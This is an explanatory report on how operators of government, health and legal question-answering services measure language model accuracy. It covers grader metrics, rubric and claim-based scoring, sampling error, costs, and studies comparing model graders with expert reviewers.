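# Scalable evaluation of language model answers in high-stakes information services

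## What is measured and why expert review is the bottleneck

Government departments, health organisations and legal publishers now run information services that answer people's questions using language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text how to write fluent replies. People ask these services about medicine, law, tax, benefits and immigration, where acting on a wrong answer can cost someone money or damage their health. Operators therefore need to know how often the answers are wrong. Doctors, lawyers and benefits specialists can judge this, but their reviews are slow and expensive, and a busy service produces far more answers than they could read. Scalable evaluation methods estimate the error rate by having programs grade most of the answers, having experts check a small share, and using statistics to combine the results.

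### How a question becomes an answer

GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that the UK's Government Digital Service built to answer questions using official guidance, is a typical service of this kind. A screenshot in the team's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) shows a user asking, "How can I apply for free childcare?"

A language model could attempt this from memory, which *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024), a test of commercial legal research tools, likens to working "closed-book". GOV.UK Chat uses the open-book alternative, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to the model with the question. *DSIT: GOV.UK Chat* (2025) and *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), both from the Government Digital Service, describe the steps.

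1. In advance, the operator cuts the guidance into short passages and converts each one into a long list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar numbers. In October 2025 the store held roughly 700,000 passages from about 100,000 pages.
2. The parent sends the question. The system rejects it if it contains something like a phone number or a card number. A language model then sorts it by type, for instance as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that guidance can answer.
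3. Software converts the question into numbers in the same way and looks up the passages closest to it in meaning. A weighting scheme moves more current and relevant documents up the ranking.
4. The language model receives the question and the passages, with an instruction to rely only on that guidance, and writes an answer.
5. A further language model check screens the draft for tone, quality and unsuitable advice. If the draft passes, the parent sees it with links to the pages behind it.

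Magesh and colleagues point out that any of these steps can introduce an error. If the search in step 3 returns the page for a different childcare scheme, the model may write a good summary of the wrong rules.

### What "accuracy" can mean

The official page on the scheme, *Free Childcare for Working Parents*, listed these rules in August 2026. Working parents in England can get 30 hours of free childcare a week, for 38 weeks a year, for a child aged 9 months to 4 years. Each parent must expect to earn a minimum amount, and neither may have an adjusted net income above £100,000. They apply online before a deadline, give the nursery an 11-digit code, and sign in every three months to confirm their details.

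An answer to the parent's question is *correct* if its statements are true. For example, "You get 30 hours a week all year round" is incorrect. An answer is *complete* if it contains what the parent needs. One that explains the application and the code but omits the three-monthly confirmation is correct but incomplete, and a parent who relies on it may lose the hours. Evaluators measure correctness by factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct. An answer with seven correct claims out of eight has a precision of 87.5%. They measure completeness by factual recall, the share of the needed facts that the answer contains. An answer with six of the ten facts the parent needed has a recall of 60%.

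*Grounded* is a separate matter. An answer is grounded if the retrieved documents support every claim in it, and this can come apart from truth in both directions. Magesh and colleagues give the example of an answer that the US Constitution protects same-sex marriage, with a citation to *Miranda v. Arizona*. The claim was true when they wrote, but the cited case has nothing to do with it. (They use "grounded" more strictly than most computer scientists, and require that the source be the law that actually governs the question.)

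The opposite failure is a well-supported answer that is wrong, often because its source is out of date. So an answer also has to be *current*. Before September 2025, the childcare guidance was titled *Get free childcare if you're working* and listed 15 hours for children under 3 and minimum expected earnings of £2,539 over three months for a parent aged 21 or over. The later figures are 30 hours and £2,643.68. A service that still stored the old page would wrongly tell a 30-year-old expecting to earn £2,600 over three months that she qualifies, and would link to a genuine government page. In law, Magesh and colleagues found a LexisNexis tool applying an abortion-law standard that the Supreme Court had overruled in 2022, while citing a real case that had not been overturned.

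Even a current answer may not be *applicable* to the person asking. The scheme covers England, so the answer misleads a parent in Cardiff. The minimum earnings depend on age and are £2,256.80 for a 19-year-old. Foster parents cannot use the online form and have to apply through their social worker and local authority. The question "How can I apply for free childcare?" contains none of these details, so the service has to ask for them or state the conditions.

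Finally, evaluators judge whether an answer is *safe to act on*. If a child turns nine months old in February, the parents must apply by 31 March to get hours from 1 April. An answer that omits this deadline is incomplete, as is one that omits the three-monthly confirmation, but a parent may have no chance to recover from missing the deadline. The Independent warned that a missed deadline usually means three months of lost childcare. Under the official dates the loss can be longer, since a parent who misses 31 March waits until 1 September. Evaluators count a wrong or missing statement that could cause serious harm as a severe error, separate from ordinary errors.

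A fluent answer can still be wrong or incomplete, because a language model writes equally smooth prose from the right page, the wrong page or no page. The government's guidance, *About GOV.UK Chat*, warns users that AI tools can confidently provide false information and advises them to double-check. Checking a linked page is a reasonable way to catch a wrong figure but a poor way to catch an omission, because the user has to read the whole page to notice what the answer left out, and by then the service has saved them little time.

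Published accuracy figures depend heavily on which of these properties the graders counted. Assessors at the Government Digital Service rate an answer as accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, and many of the answers they rate as inaccurate are partial ones. Magesh and colleagues labelled partially correct answers as correct. Under their rule, the childcare answer that omits the three-monthly confirmation would probably count as correct, although the Government Digital Service would probably rate it as inaccurate. Accuracy percentages from the two sources are therefore not directly comparable.

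### Measuring the grader

Once an operator has decided what counts as a pass, a person or a program has to apply the rule. An expert label is a qualified person's verdict on one answer, and evaluators treat it as the truth. An automated grader is any program that scores answers without a person. A model grader is an automated grader that uses a language model, and researchers usually call this technique "LLM-as-a-judge".

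Suppose experts label 200 answers and a model grader scores the same 200.

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 153 | 17 | 170 |
| Experts fail | 9 | 21 | 30 |
| Total | 162 | 38 | 200 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of correct answers that the grader passes, 153 of 170 or 90%. *Specificity* is the share of wrong answers that it fails, 21 of 30 or 70%. *Agreement* is the share of all answers on which the two verdicts match, 174 of 200 or 87%.

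Agreement is the figure people quote most, and it flatters the grader when most answers are good. A program that passed everything would agree with these experts 85% of the time while catching no errors at all. *Cohen's kappa* adjusts for this. It takes the agreement beyond what chance would produce and divides it by the most that was possible beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

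The experts pass 85% of answers and the grader passes 81%. By chance alone, they would both pass 0.85 × 0.81 of the answers and both fail 0.15 × 0.19, so they would agree on 71.7%. They actually agree on 87%, so kappa is (0.87 − 0.717) / (1 − 0.717), or about 0.54. Kappa is zero for the program that passes everything.

The same level of agreement can thus produce very different kappas. When Magesh and colleagues had 48 answers put through a second legal review, the labels matched 85.4% of the time, slightly less than in the table, yet kappa was 0.77. They used three labels, which were more evenly distributed, so the agreement expected by chance was only about 37%. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, which concerns patients' questions around surgery, a model grader matched physicians on 93.1% of answers, with a kappa of 0.852.

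In the table, the experts passed 85% of the answers and the grader passed 81%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect grader's raw pass rate is generally a biased estimate of accuracy. A grader with the error rates in the table understates accuracy when the true figure is above 75% and overstates it when the true figure is lower. An operator who has some expert labels can correct for this bias.

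Treating the expert label as truth is a simplification. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge* (Williams, Rutunda and colleagues, 2026), six clinicians scored answers to questions from Rwandan health workers, and the average kappa between two clinicians was 0.32. Some of this disagreement comes from the task, because scoring eleven criteria on five-point scales leaves more room to differ than a pass or a fail. Still, the result suggests that a grader could fall short of perfect agreement with one expert partly because experts disagree with each other.

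### Sampling error

Experts who read only some of the answers get an estimate, and a different random sample would have given a slightly different one. The *standard error* is the typical size of that variation. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for a pass rate *p* measured on *n* independent questions:

standard error = √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

With 85% accuracy and 200 reviews, the standard error is 2.5 percentage points. A 95% *confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from about 80% to 90%. (If one repeated the evaluation many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true rate.) With 5,000 reviews, 25 times as many, the standard error falls by a factor of five to 0.5 points, and the interval narrows to between 84% and 86%.

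That formula assumes the reviews are independent. A model is likely to get ten rewordings of the childcare question all right or all wrong, so they provide much less information than ten separate questions. On one reading-comprehension test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was about three times the naive one. At that ratio, 200 reviews give about as much precision as 22 independent ones.

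### What the reviews cost

Suppose, purely for illustration, that an expert takes 10 minutes over an answer and costs $20, and that a model grader costs 2 cents.

| | Expert time | Cost | Standard error at 85% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 expert reviews | 33 hours | $4,000 | 2.5 points |
| 5,000 expert reviews | 833 hours | $100,000 | 0.5 points |
| 5,000 model grades | none | $100 | about 0.5 points, plus the grader's bias |

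These round numbers are plausible. *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare* (Croxford, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians averaged 10 minutes to score one summary of a patient's records, while a model grader needed 22 seconds and about 5 cents. American family physicians earned an average of $115.77 an hour in the Bureau of Labor Statistics figures for May 2023, or about $19 for ten minutes. For lawyers, O*NET OnLine's *National Wages 23-1011.00* gives $72.67 an hour, or about $12 for ten minutes. Specialists can cost far more, and *Metric Match* (2026) cites up to $500 an hour for oncologists.

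Human review costs a thousand times as much as model grading in the illustration, but the ratio varies a good deal. Williams and colleagues paid $9.17 per response for human review and about 12 cents for their most expensive model grader, a ratio of 75. At their prices, grading 5,000 answers would cost about $46,000 by hand and $600 by machine.

Operators also have to repeat expert review, because guidance changes, suppliers replace models, and a language model may answer the same question differently tomorrow. Elicit, a company that uses language models to search scientific papers, describes in *Trust at scale* having to repeat manual checks after every change. It tried contractors from a crowdsourcing firm, who were cheaper and faster than experts but generally lacked the specialist knowledge. In practice, experts see a small fraction of the output. In the web pilot of GOV.UK Chat, users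 asked 23,838 questions, and the Government Digital Service scored 1,084 question-answer pairs by hand, equivalent to less than 5% of the questions asked.

An operator with a limited budget then has three things to decide, one of which is who grades the answers. Grading with a model is cheaper, but 5,000 grades from the model in the earlier table would give a narrow interval of roughly 80% to 82% when the true accuracy is 85%. Experiments in which experts and automated graders score the same answers show how large such errors are.

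Another choice is how many answers the experts review, and which ones. The most directly relevant research is statistical work on combining a few expert labels with many machine grades.

Finally, evaluators must choose which questions to ask, and no amount of grading makes up for a bad choice. If one answer in 500 contains a severe error, a random sample of 200 answers has about a two-in-three chance of containing none. Benchmarks written by physicians and product tests run by lawyers can deliberately include difficult cases, whereas checks on live services are closer to what the public asks. Only trials with users show what people do after reading the answer.

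## How automated graders work

An automated grader can be as simple as a search for an expected phrase or as elaborate as a language model that researches the question from scratch. More elaborate graders handle more varied wording and longer answers, but they cost more to run and have more steps that can fail.

Suppose someone who became self-employed in the UK in June 2024 asks a tax service what they have to do. An expert's reference answer contains five facts: the person must register for Self Assessment by 5 October 2025, must send an online return by 31 January 2026, must pay the tax by the same day, will face a £100 penalty if the return is late, and must keep business records for at least five years after the January deadline. The service's answer makes six claims.

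| Claim in the answer | True? | Covers a reference fact? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register by 5 October 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| 2. Send an online return by 31 January 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| 3. A paper return is due by 31 October 2025 | Yes | No |
| 4. Pay the tax by 31 January 2026 | Yes | Yes |
| 5. A late return brings a £100 penalty | Yes | Yes |
| 6. Keep records for 22 months after the tax year ends | No | No |

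The sixth claim is a real rule, but it applies to taxpayers with no business or rental income. If this person followed it, they would throw the records away about four years too early.

### Matching text

The simplest grader searches the answer for expected strings or patterns and returns a pass or a fail. It costs almost nothing to run and gives the same result every time. It suits details that can be written correctly in only one way, such as a form number or a web link.

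Exact matching does badly on prose. Badshah and Sajjad (2025) point out in *DAFE* that it treats "nuclear weapon" and "atomic bomb" as different answers. They tried a lenient version, which passes any answer containing the reference text, on 7,500 answers to general-knowledge questions. It wrongly passed only 11. Nearly all its errors were correct answers marked wrong, so it severely understated the models' accuracy. In the tax example, a search for "31 January 2026" would fail an answer that said "by the end of next January" and pass one that said "you need not file by 31 January 2026".

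Measures such as ROUGE and BERTScore rate how closely an answer matches the wording or meaning of a reference text. They are poor at detecting factual errors, because replacing "five years" with "22 months" hardly changes the overlap. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading legal answers, cites a study of legal summaries in which experts' scores correlated at only 0.13 to 0.21 with ROUGE and 0.07 with BERTScore.

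### Comparing an answer with a reference answer

A model grader can recognize a correct answer that is worded differently from the reference answer. It receives the question, the service's answer and the reference answer, and returns a verdict on whether the two answers agree, often with a short explanation. The reference makes grading much easier. According to research that Nagl reviews, model graders without a reference agree with experts only on questions the graders could have answered themselves.

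Elicit uses an automated grader to compare the facts its product extracts from scientific papers against reference answers. For a trial of the herb ashwagandha, the reference answer gives the daily dose and the length of treatment, and the product's answer adds the brand name and the number of tablets. Elicit prompts the grader to judge whether the core meaning is the same, so that the extra detail does not count as an error.

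A typical failure is that the grader relies on what it learned in training instead of the reference. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct references with wrong ones and told thirteen graders to mark answers against them. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy as a grader fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Graders often rejected answers that matched their reference. GPT-5 fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%, so the problem is much smaller in some newer models.

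The experiment is artificial, but the same conflict arises whenever a rule changes after the grader's training. A grader trained when the rule was 15 hours of free childcare may fail an answer that correctly gives 30. Badshah and Sajjad found the opposite error in a sports question. A model's answer gave January 2023 as the date two American football teams last met, and the grader passed it although the reference gave November 2024.

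Reference-based graders can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a test of legal question answering, reports that the grader failed answers that people had passed in 10.8% of cases and passed answers that people had failed in 0.9%. Some of the answers the grader failed were consistent with the reference but less specific.

### Marking a rubric

A rubric replaces the single comparison with a list of criteria. An expert writes the list and gives each criterion points, positive for things a good answer contains and negative for faults. The grader receives the question, the answer and the criteria, and marks each criterion as met or not met. Ordinary code should then add up the points, because language models make mistakes when adding, as Nagl notes.

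For *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, professionals wrote 10 to 30 criteria per question and gave each a weight from −10 to +10. HealthBench, a medical benchmark written by physicians, uses the same range. The PRBench experts first chose one of six severity levels and then a number within it, which made the weights less arbitrary. Each criterion had to test one thing and contain everything the grader needed to decide whether an answer met it.

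A rubric for the tax question might look like this.

| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Gives the registration deadline | +8 | Yes |
| Gives the deadline for the online return | +8 | Yes |
| Gives the deadline for payment | +8 | Yes |
| Mentions the £100 penalty | +4 | Yes |
| Says to keep records for at least five years after the deadline | +4 | No |
| Gives a record-keeping period that is too short | −6 | Yes |
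| Advises leaving cash income off the return | −10 | No |

The score is

score = (sum of points for all criteria met, including negative ones) / (sum of all positive points)

which here is (8 + 8 + 8 + 4 − 6) / (8 + 8 + 8 + 4 + 4) = 22/32, or 0.69. Without the penalty it would be 0.88.

The two rows about records partly overlap, although Akyürek and colleagues' rules forbid penalizing the same mistake twice. The overlap is there so that a false statement loses more points than an omission. *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026) does this with one criterion, which can earn full credit, half credit, nothing for an omission, or minus half for an error. Penalties can also outweigh the credit for good content. In *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026), which covers summaries of clinical evidence, one invented citation loses 6 points, while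 getting both the direction and the size of an effect right earns 5.

Penalties can push a score below zero, and evaluators handle this in different ways. Suppose a second answer says only that cash income can stay off the return. It scores −10/32, or −0.31. Akyürek and colleagues average the scores first and limit only the average to the range from 0 to 1, so the two answers together get 0.19. *CoCA* (2026) raises each negative score to zero before averaging, which gives 0.34. Under that rule, an answer with dangerous advice never scores lower than a blank one. Descriptions of HealthBench's own scoring differ. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes averaging first, whereas *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes limiting each answer's score.

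Averaging can also give an answer credit for scattered details even if the answer misses the main point. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 equally weighted criteria per case, gives no credit until an answer meets 10 of them. An answer that meets 20 scores 11/21, or 52%, instead of the 67% a plain average would give. The threshold is 10 because physicians' own written answers met about that many on average. This suggests that a rubric can require far more than a competent doctor would write, so a low score does not necessarily mean a bad answer.

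Graders sometimes misread negative criteria, because these are "met" when the answer has the fault they describe. The prompt in *LexRubric* (2026), a legal benchmark, explains this in several sentences. More seriously, graders tend to overlook faults that no criterion mentions, as *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) argues. Nagl describes a Polish examination in which a model grader, given the official criteria and the correct legal analysis, awarded three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The examiners gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. Rubrics are also slow to write. For one set of Chinese legal tasks in Nagl's survey, each question and its rubric took about three hours of expert time.

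### Splitting an answer into claims

Another approach checks the answer claim by claim. A language model splits the answer into claims and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. For each claim, the grader looks up evidence in a reference answer, a fixed set of documents or the web, and labels the claim as supported or not. Some graders use finer labels. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes irrelevant, unverifiable and non-factual claims, but counts only supported claims in the answer's favour.

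The tax answer has five correct claims out of six and covers four of the five reference facts, so

factual precision = correct claims / all claims in the answer = 5/6 = 0.83

factual recall = reference facts covered / all reference facts = 4/5 = 0.80

The precision figure depends on what the grader checks against. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) counts a statement as a false positive if the reference answer does not directly support it. By that rule, the true claim about paper returns counts as an error, and precision falls to 4/6, or 0.67. A short reference answer therefore lowers a service's precision when the service adds correct, helpful information that the reference leaves out.

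Measuring precision and recall also requires splitting different texts. To find false claims, the grader splits the service's answer. To find omissions, it has to split the reference, because a list of what the answer says doesn't show what it left out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, tested this with answers containing only half of the reference content. GPT-4.1 correctly labelled 16% of these as partial when it split the answer and 87% when it split the reference. Splitting the reference used 28–29% more text than a general instruction to judge accuracy and completeness. The test favoured splitting the reference because Zhang had made the partial answers by deleting reference facts. When Zhang labelled 60 answers by hand and accepted some incomplete ones as good enough, splitting the answer did slightly better. An operator has to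 decide how much completeness matters before choosing which text to split.

Two important early graders are FActScore (2023), which checks claims in short biographies, and SAFE (2024), which covers other subjects and adds web searches. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) reports that FActScore's method of splitting text into claims is specific to biographies, and that critics found SAFE discards many checkable claims as irrelevant. SAFE is also slow. Among later graders, VeriScore (2024) focuses on verifiable claims, FastFact (2025) runs fewer searches, and ElementCheck (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) leaves most sentences whole. The *ElementCheck* paper also compares four of these methods using the same language model.

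| Method | Units checked per answer | Model calls per answer | Searches per answer | Sentences given a verdict | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94 | 125 | 94 | 96% | 54% |
| VeriScore | 34 | 45 | 34 | 74% | 65% |
| FastFact | 17 | 23 | 5 | 44% | 59% |
| ElementCheck | 18 | 26 | 21 | 81% | 65% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so guessing scores 50%. ElementCheck maps which people, things and dates a sentence links together. It checks a simple sentence whole, and breaks up a complicated one only to find the doubtful part and run a second search on it. In a version that could use the second search on any sentence, this step raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%. However, Wang and colleagues are reporting on their own method. On sentences that both methods covered, ElementCheck was no better than VeriScore at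 telling supported from unsupported. Its advantages in cost and coverage are clearer. With a small language model and open web searches, none of the four methods was accurate enough for an operator to accept its verdicts uncorrected.

Splitting an answer into claims can introduce errors. If the model changes "22 months" to "five years" when it rewrites a claim, the checker can approve something the answer never said. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that such changes inflate factuality scores. They may be rare with a good model. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 split claims, in which one misstated the original and 13 made no sense alone. Those claims came from biographies and from scientific and geographical topics. Tax and benefits rules probably carry more conditions, and omitting a condition such as "if you are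 self-employed" can make a true claim false.

### Why a grounded claim can be wrong

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) reports that the source a grader sees matters more than how good the grader is. In one example, an assistant was asked what a second floor costs to build and replied that its retrieved passages did not give a cost. A grader that saw only the answer approved it three times. Given the passages, the same grader found that one of them gave a cost of $100 to $300 per square foot. Across three graders whose prices differed by more than a factor of ten, balanced accuracy was 57–59% without the source and 78–80% with it. Showing a grader only the most relevant 11% of the source preserved 98% of its ability to find errors.

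For a service with a fixed body of guidance, checking claims against retrieved pages is fairly effective and takes few resources. It may not need a language model. Kumar and colleagues found that a small program trained only to judge whether one text follows from another caught about as many errors as a language model and raised a quarter fewer false alarms, though it failed on summaries that paraphrase heavily.

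But an answer can pass this check and still be wrong, because the check establishes only groundedness. Suppose the service retrieved the official page on record-keeping for people without a business. Claim 6 matches that page word for word, so a groundedness grader passes it and the answer scores six out of six. An outdated page causes the same problem, as with the childcare guidance that still listed 15 hours. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) also lists misreading a source as a way an answer can be grounded but incorrect.

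To catch claim 6, the grader needs something the service did not choose, such as an expert's reference answer or the current page for this user's circumstances. An operator can also have the grader check the page's date and the group it covers before comparing any claims, but this works only if the question includes enough detail about the user.

### Graders that search for evidence

Some graders look for that independent evidence themselves. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes them as running a loop. Given the question and the answer, the grader picks something to check, uses a tool such as a web search, a document store or a calculator, adds the result to its notes, and decides whether to continue. It outputs a verdict with a record of the evidence. In the tax example, it could search for the record-keeping rules for self-employed people, find the five-year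 rule and fail claim 6, even though the service had retrieved the wrong page.

Operators have to choose when the loop ends. Some graders run a fixed list of checks. Others stop when the evidence seems sufficient or when several models agree, but You and colleagues caution that such agreement does not amount to calibrated confidence. An early mistake also carries forward. If the grader's first search finds the page for people without a business, every later step may build on it, and the citations will make the wrong verdict look well researched. More material does not necessarily help, since doubling the number of search results slightly lowered balanced accuracy in Wang and colleagues' tests.

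These graders have a mixed record so far. You et al. compared five of them on standard tests and found uneven gains, though those tests mostly measured preferences between answers, not the ability to find evidence. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested a related task, in which model graders had to spot faults that researchers had planted in the work of AI research agents. The best grader scored 47.5% on the finished reports, and failures of groundedness were among the hardest to detect.

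### Elicit's trade between scale, trust and flexibility

Elicit judges its evaluation methods by scale (how quickly and cheaply the team can repeat a check), trust (how accurate the check is), and flexibility (how easily it adapts to new tasks). Manual checks by staff are fairly trustworthy but slow. Public benchmarks are fast and can be trustworthy, but they rarely match the product's tasks. A model grader is fast and flexible, but the company had no reason to trust one.

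Elicit responded by checking the grader itself, a process it calls a "meta-eval". People score a set of answers, and the team compares their scores with the grader's. If agreement is poor, the team changes the prompt or the model and tries again. Elicit estimates that this takes less than a day. For extracting facts from papers, it also built several hundred reference answers by hand. This raised trust further but made the evaluation worse on the other two qualities. The references took a long time to write, some contained mistakes that staff found only when they read the detailed results, and they were no use for tasks such as summaries, where many different answers are acceptable.

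Elicit believes that an automated grader with good references performs about as well as hired experts. It published no agreement figures, so its account is better evidence of what takes the most work than of how accurate the grading is. A dose extracted from a paper is also easier to grade than advice to a taxpayer, because the paper does not change and the answer does not depend on who is asking.

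### Verdicts, pairs and panels

Graders can return a pass or fail, or a score on a scale. Nagl finds that yes-or-no criteria produce better agreement than finer labels, but adds that this is partly because they discard information. Elicit uses both. It rates invented content in summaries as none, minor if the meaning stays intact, or major if it could mislead. High-stakes services have good reason to copy this three-way split, because a pass rate counts an answer that omits a penalty figure the same as one that advises hiding income.

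A grader can also compare two answers and choose the better one. People seem to find this easier. In one study that Nagl describes, lawyers judged answers written at three levels of quality. Their choices between pairs correlated with those levels at 0.91, compared with 0.15 for their rubric scores. The researchers had created the levels artificially, so the answers differed in every respect at once. Comparing pairs can help an operator choose between two versions of a service, but it cannot measure an error rate, because the better of two answers may still be wrong.

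In Badshah and Sajjad's method, two inexpensive models grade each answer, and a third model votes only if they disagree. With only two possible verdicts, this gives the same result as having all three grade every answer, because the third vote can never overturn two that agree. Each answer needs an average of 2 + *d* gradings, where *d* is the rate of disagreement. That rate reached 44% on questions about recent events, so those answers needed an average of 2.44 gradings instead of 3. On a set of ambiguous questions, adding the third vote raised agreement with human raters, measured by kappa, from 0.47 to 0.77.

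Arbitration does nothing when the first two models make the same mistake, which is a real risk if they learned from similar text. Both might accept the 22-month rule, for example. Agreement among graders is weak evidence of accuracy. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying a rubric without human labels made model graders agree more with each other but not with people. There is evidence that models favour their own writing, which may explain why Elicit sometimes got more trustworthy results when one company's model graded another's.

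### Tuning the prompt on separate data

An operator usually improves a grader by rewriting its prompt, and needs expert labels to know whether a change helped. If experts have labelled 300 answers, the operator might use 100 of them to compare prompts and study the grader's mistakes. *RubricCraft* (2026) describes one method, ALLURE, which adds the worst of those mistakes to the prompt as examples. The operator then stops changing the prompt and runs the grader once on the other 200 answers, and only the result on those 200 counts as validation.

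The answers used to choose a prompt should be kept separate from those used to validate it, because when many prompts are tried on the same answers, the best score is partly luck. If 20 prompts each had a true agreement of 85% with experts, and their errors were independent, the best of them would usually reach 92% or more on a set of 50 answers. On new answers, it would agree with experts about 85% of the time. Real prompts tend to make similar errors, so the effect is normally smaller, but it always makes the grader look better than it is. Different wordings of one question should all go into the same set, since otherwise the prompt will have been chosen using questions that also appear in the validation set.

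Zheng and colleagues used a more demanding split, training a small grader on physicians' verdicts about answers from 12 language models and testing it on answers from 11 others. This shows whether a grader stays accurate when the service changes its model, which a random split of one model's answers cannot show.

The criteria also have to be final before validation. *RubricCraft* describes "criteria drift", in which people change their minds about what they want as they read more answers. *EvidenceAgentBench* adds a quick check for this stage, which is to give the grader an empty answer and confirm that it marks every criterion as not met.

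Any later change to the prompt or the grader model requires validating the grader again. Elicit found that this made its choices "sticky", and it was still using older versions of GPT-4 to grade extraction when it described the method. Keeping the old grader makes scores comparable over time, but it may also preserve a weakness, given how readily GPT-4o ignored references that contradicted its memory.

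## Experiments that compare automated graders with experts

Researchers test an automated grader by measuring how closely its grades agree with those qualified people give the same answers. For comparison, most studies also measure how often two people agree with each other.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran the best-known early study of this kind, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They wrote 80 two-part questions, called MT-Bench, on subjects from travel writing to algebra, and collected answers from six chatbots. GPT-4 and 58 people then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a person 85% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81% of the time. Results like this helped make model graders common.

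The figures are less impressive than they look because they exclude ties, including cases in which GPT-4 changed its choice when the two answers swapped places. This removed over a third of the comparisons. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Agreement also rose from about 70% when two chatbots were evenly matched to nearly 100% when one was much better.

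There are stronger reasons not to apply the result to medical or tax answers. The human judges were mostly graduate students, whom Zheng and colleagues counted as experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers. The judges chose the answer they preferred, combining accuracy, relevance and creativity in one judgment, so a clear, friendly answer with the wrong filing deadline could win. Zheng and colleagues also acknowledge that they largely neglected safety.

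### Graders do badly on questions they cannot answer

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) tested correctness directly. Financial professionals wrote BFF-Bench, a set of 160 business and finance questions with reference answers. One question gives the payments on a two-year telephone lease and asks how the lease affects the year's accounts. Each question-and-answer pair took about an hour to write and check.

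Six language models produced 1,200 answers to the BFF-Bench questions and to 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Each answer received three human labels, and the financial professionals labelled all the BFF-Bench answers. They failed an answer if any part of it was wrong. Krumdick and colleagues dropped the 14% of answers that had no clear verdict from the labels. Five of the six models then graded the rest, with and without the reference answers.

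Every grader had also answered the questions, so the researchers could separate those it got right from those it got wrong. The table gives Cohen's kappa between each grader and the human labels.

| Grader | Answered correctly, no reference | Answered correctly, expert reference | Answered wrongly, no reference | Answered wrongly, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
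| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi 4 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.18 | 0.65 |

Without a reference, the graders agreed with experts little better than chance on questions the graders had themselves answered wrongly. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.81 on the same answers once it had the reference, so most of the gap cannot be explained by the fact that kappa can be low when nearly all the answers to a hard question are wrong.

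This is a serious problem for an operator who uses the same model to write and grade answers, because the grader will tend to be weakest on the questions the service gets wrong. Wrong answers were common in BFF-Bench, where even GPT-4o, the best of the six models, answered only 68% of the questions correctly.

Giving a grader its own answer as the reference does not help. When GPT-4o graded this way, its kappa fell from 0.16 to 0.13 on the questions it had answered wrongly. With expert references, even Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, graded better than GPT-4o did without them.

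A model can write the reference answer, but a person has to check it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the average kappa across the five graders was 0.69 with references written by people and 0.61 with GPT-4o's own verified answers. It was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 when people had inserted a mistake into the reference. Experts can therefore save time by checking drafts, but an unchecked draft can be worse than no reference. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed the 40 reference answers that GPT-4 had written for the maths and reasoning part of MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning.

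The graders in this experiment date from 2024, and current models would probably answer more of the questions. I expect the weak area to shrink but not disappear, especially where a rule has changed since the grader was trained.

 The BFF-Bench questions also have one right answer by design, which many questions to a public service do not.

### When a reference answer misleads the grader

A reference answer can make grading worse when many different answers are acceptable. Kumar and colleagues, whose experiments on showing graders the source are described earlier, also tested a grader with and without a reference answer. They used the same grader and instructions in both conditions and compared its verdicts with existing human labels from public datasets. The table gives balanced accuracy, for which guessing scores 50%.

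| What the grader saw besides the text it graded | News summaries | Questions with one right answer |
|---|---|---|
| No source or reference | 57% | 65% |
| Reference only | 55% | 92% |
| Source only | 77% | 85% |
| Source and reference | 62% | 90% |

For news summaries, the source was the original article and the reference was a summary written by a person. Giving the grader the reference as well as the article raised the share of correct sentences it wrongly flagged from 31% to 70%. This is probably because two good summaries can select different facts, and the grader treated anything missing from the reference as unsupported. The reference helped with questions that have one right answer, though part of that gain is mechanical because a correct answer more or less repeats the reference.

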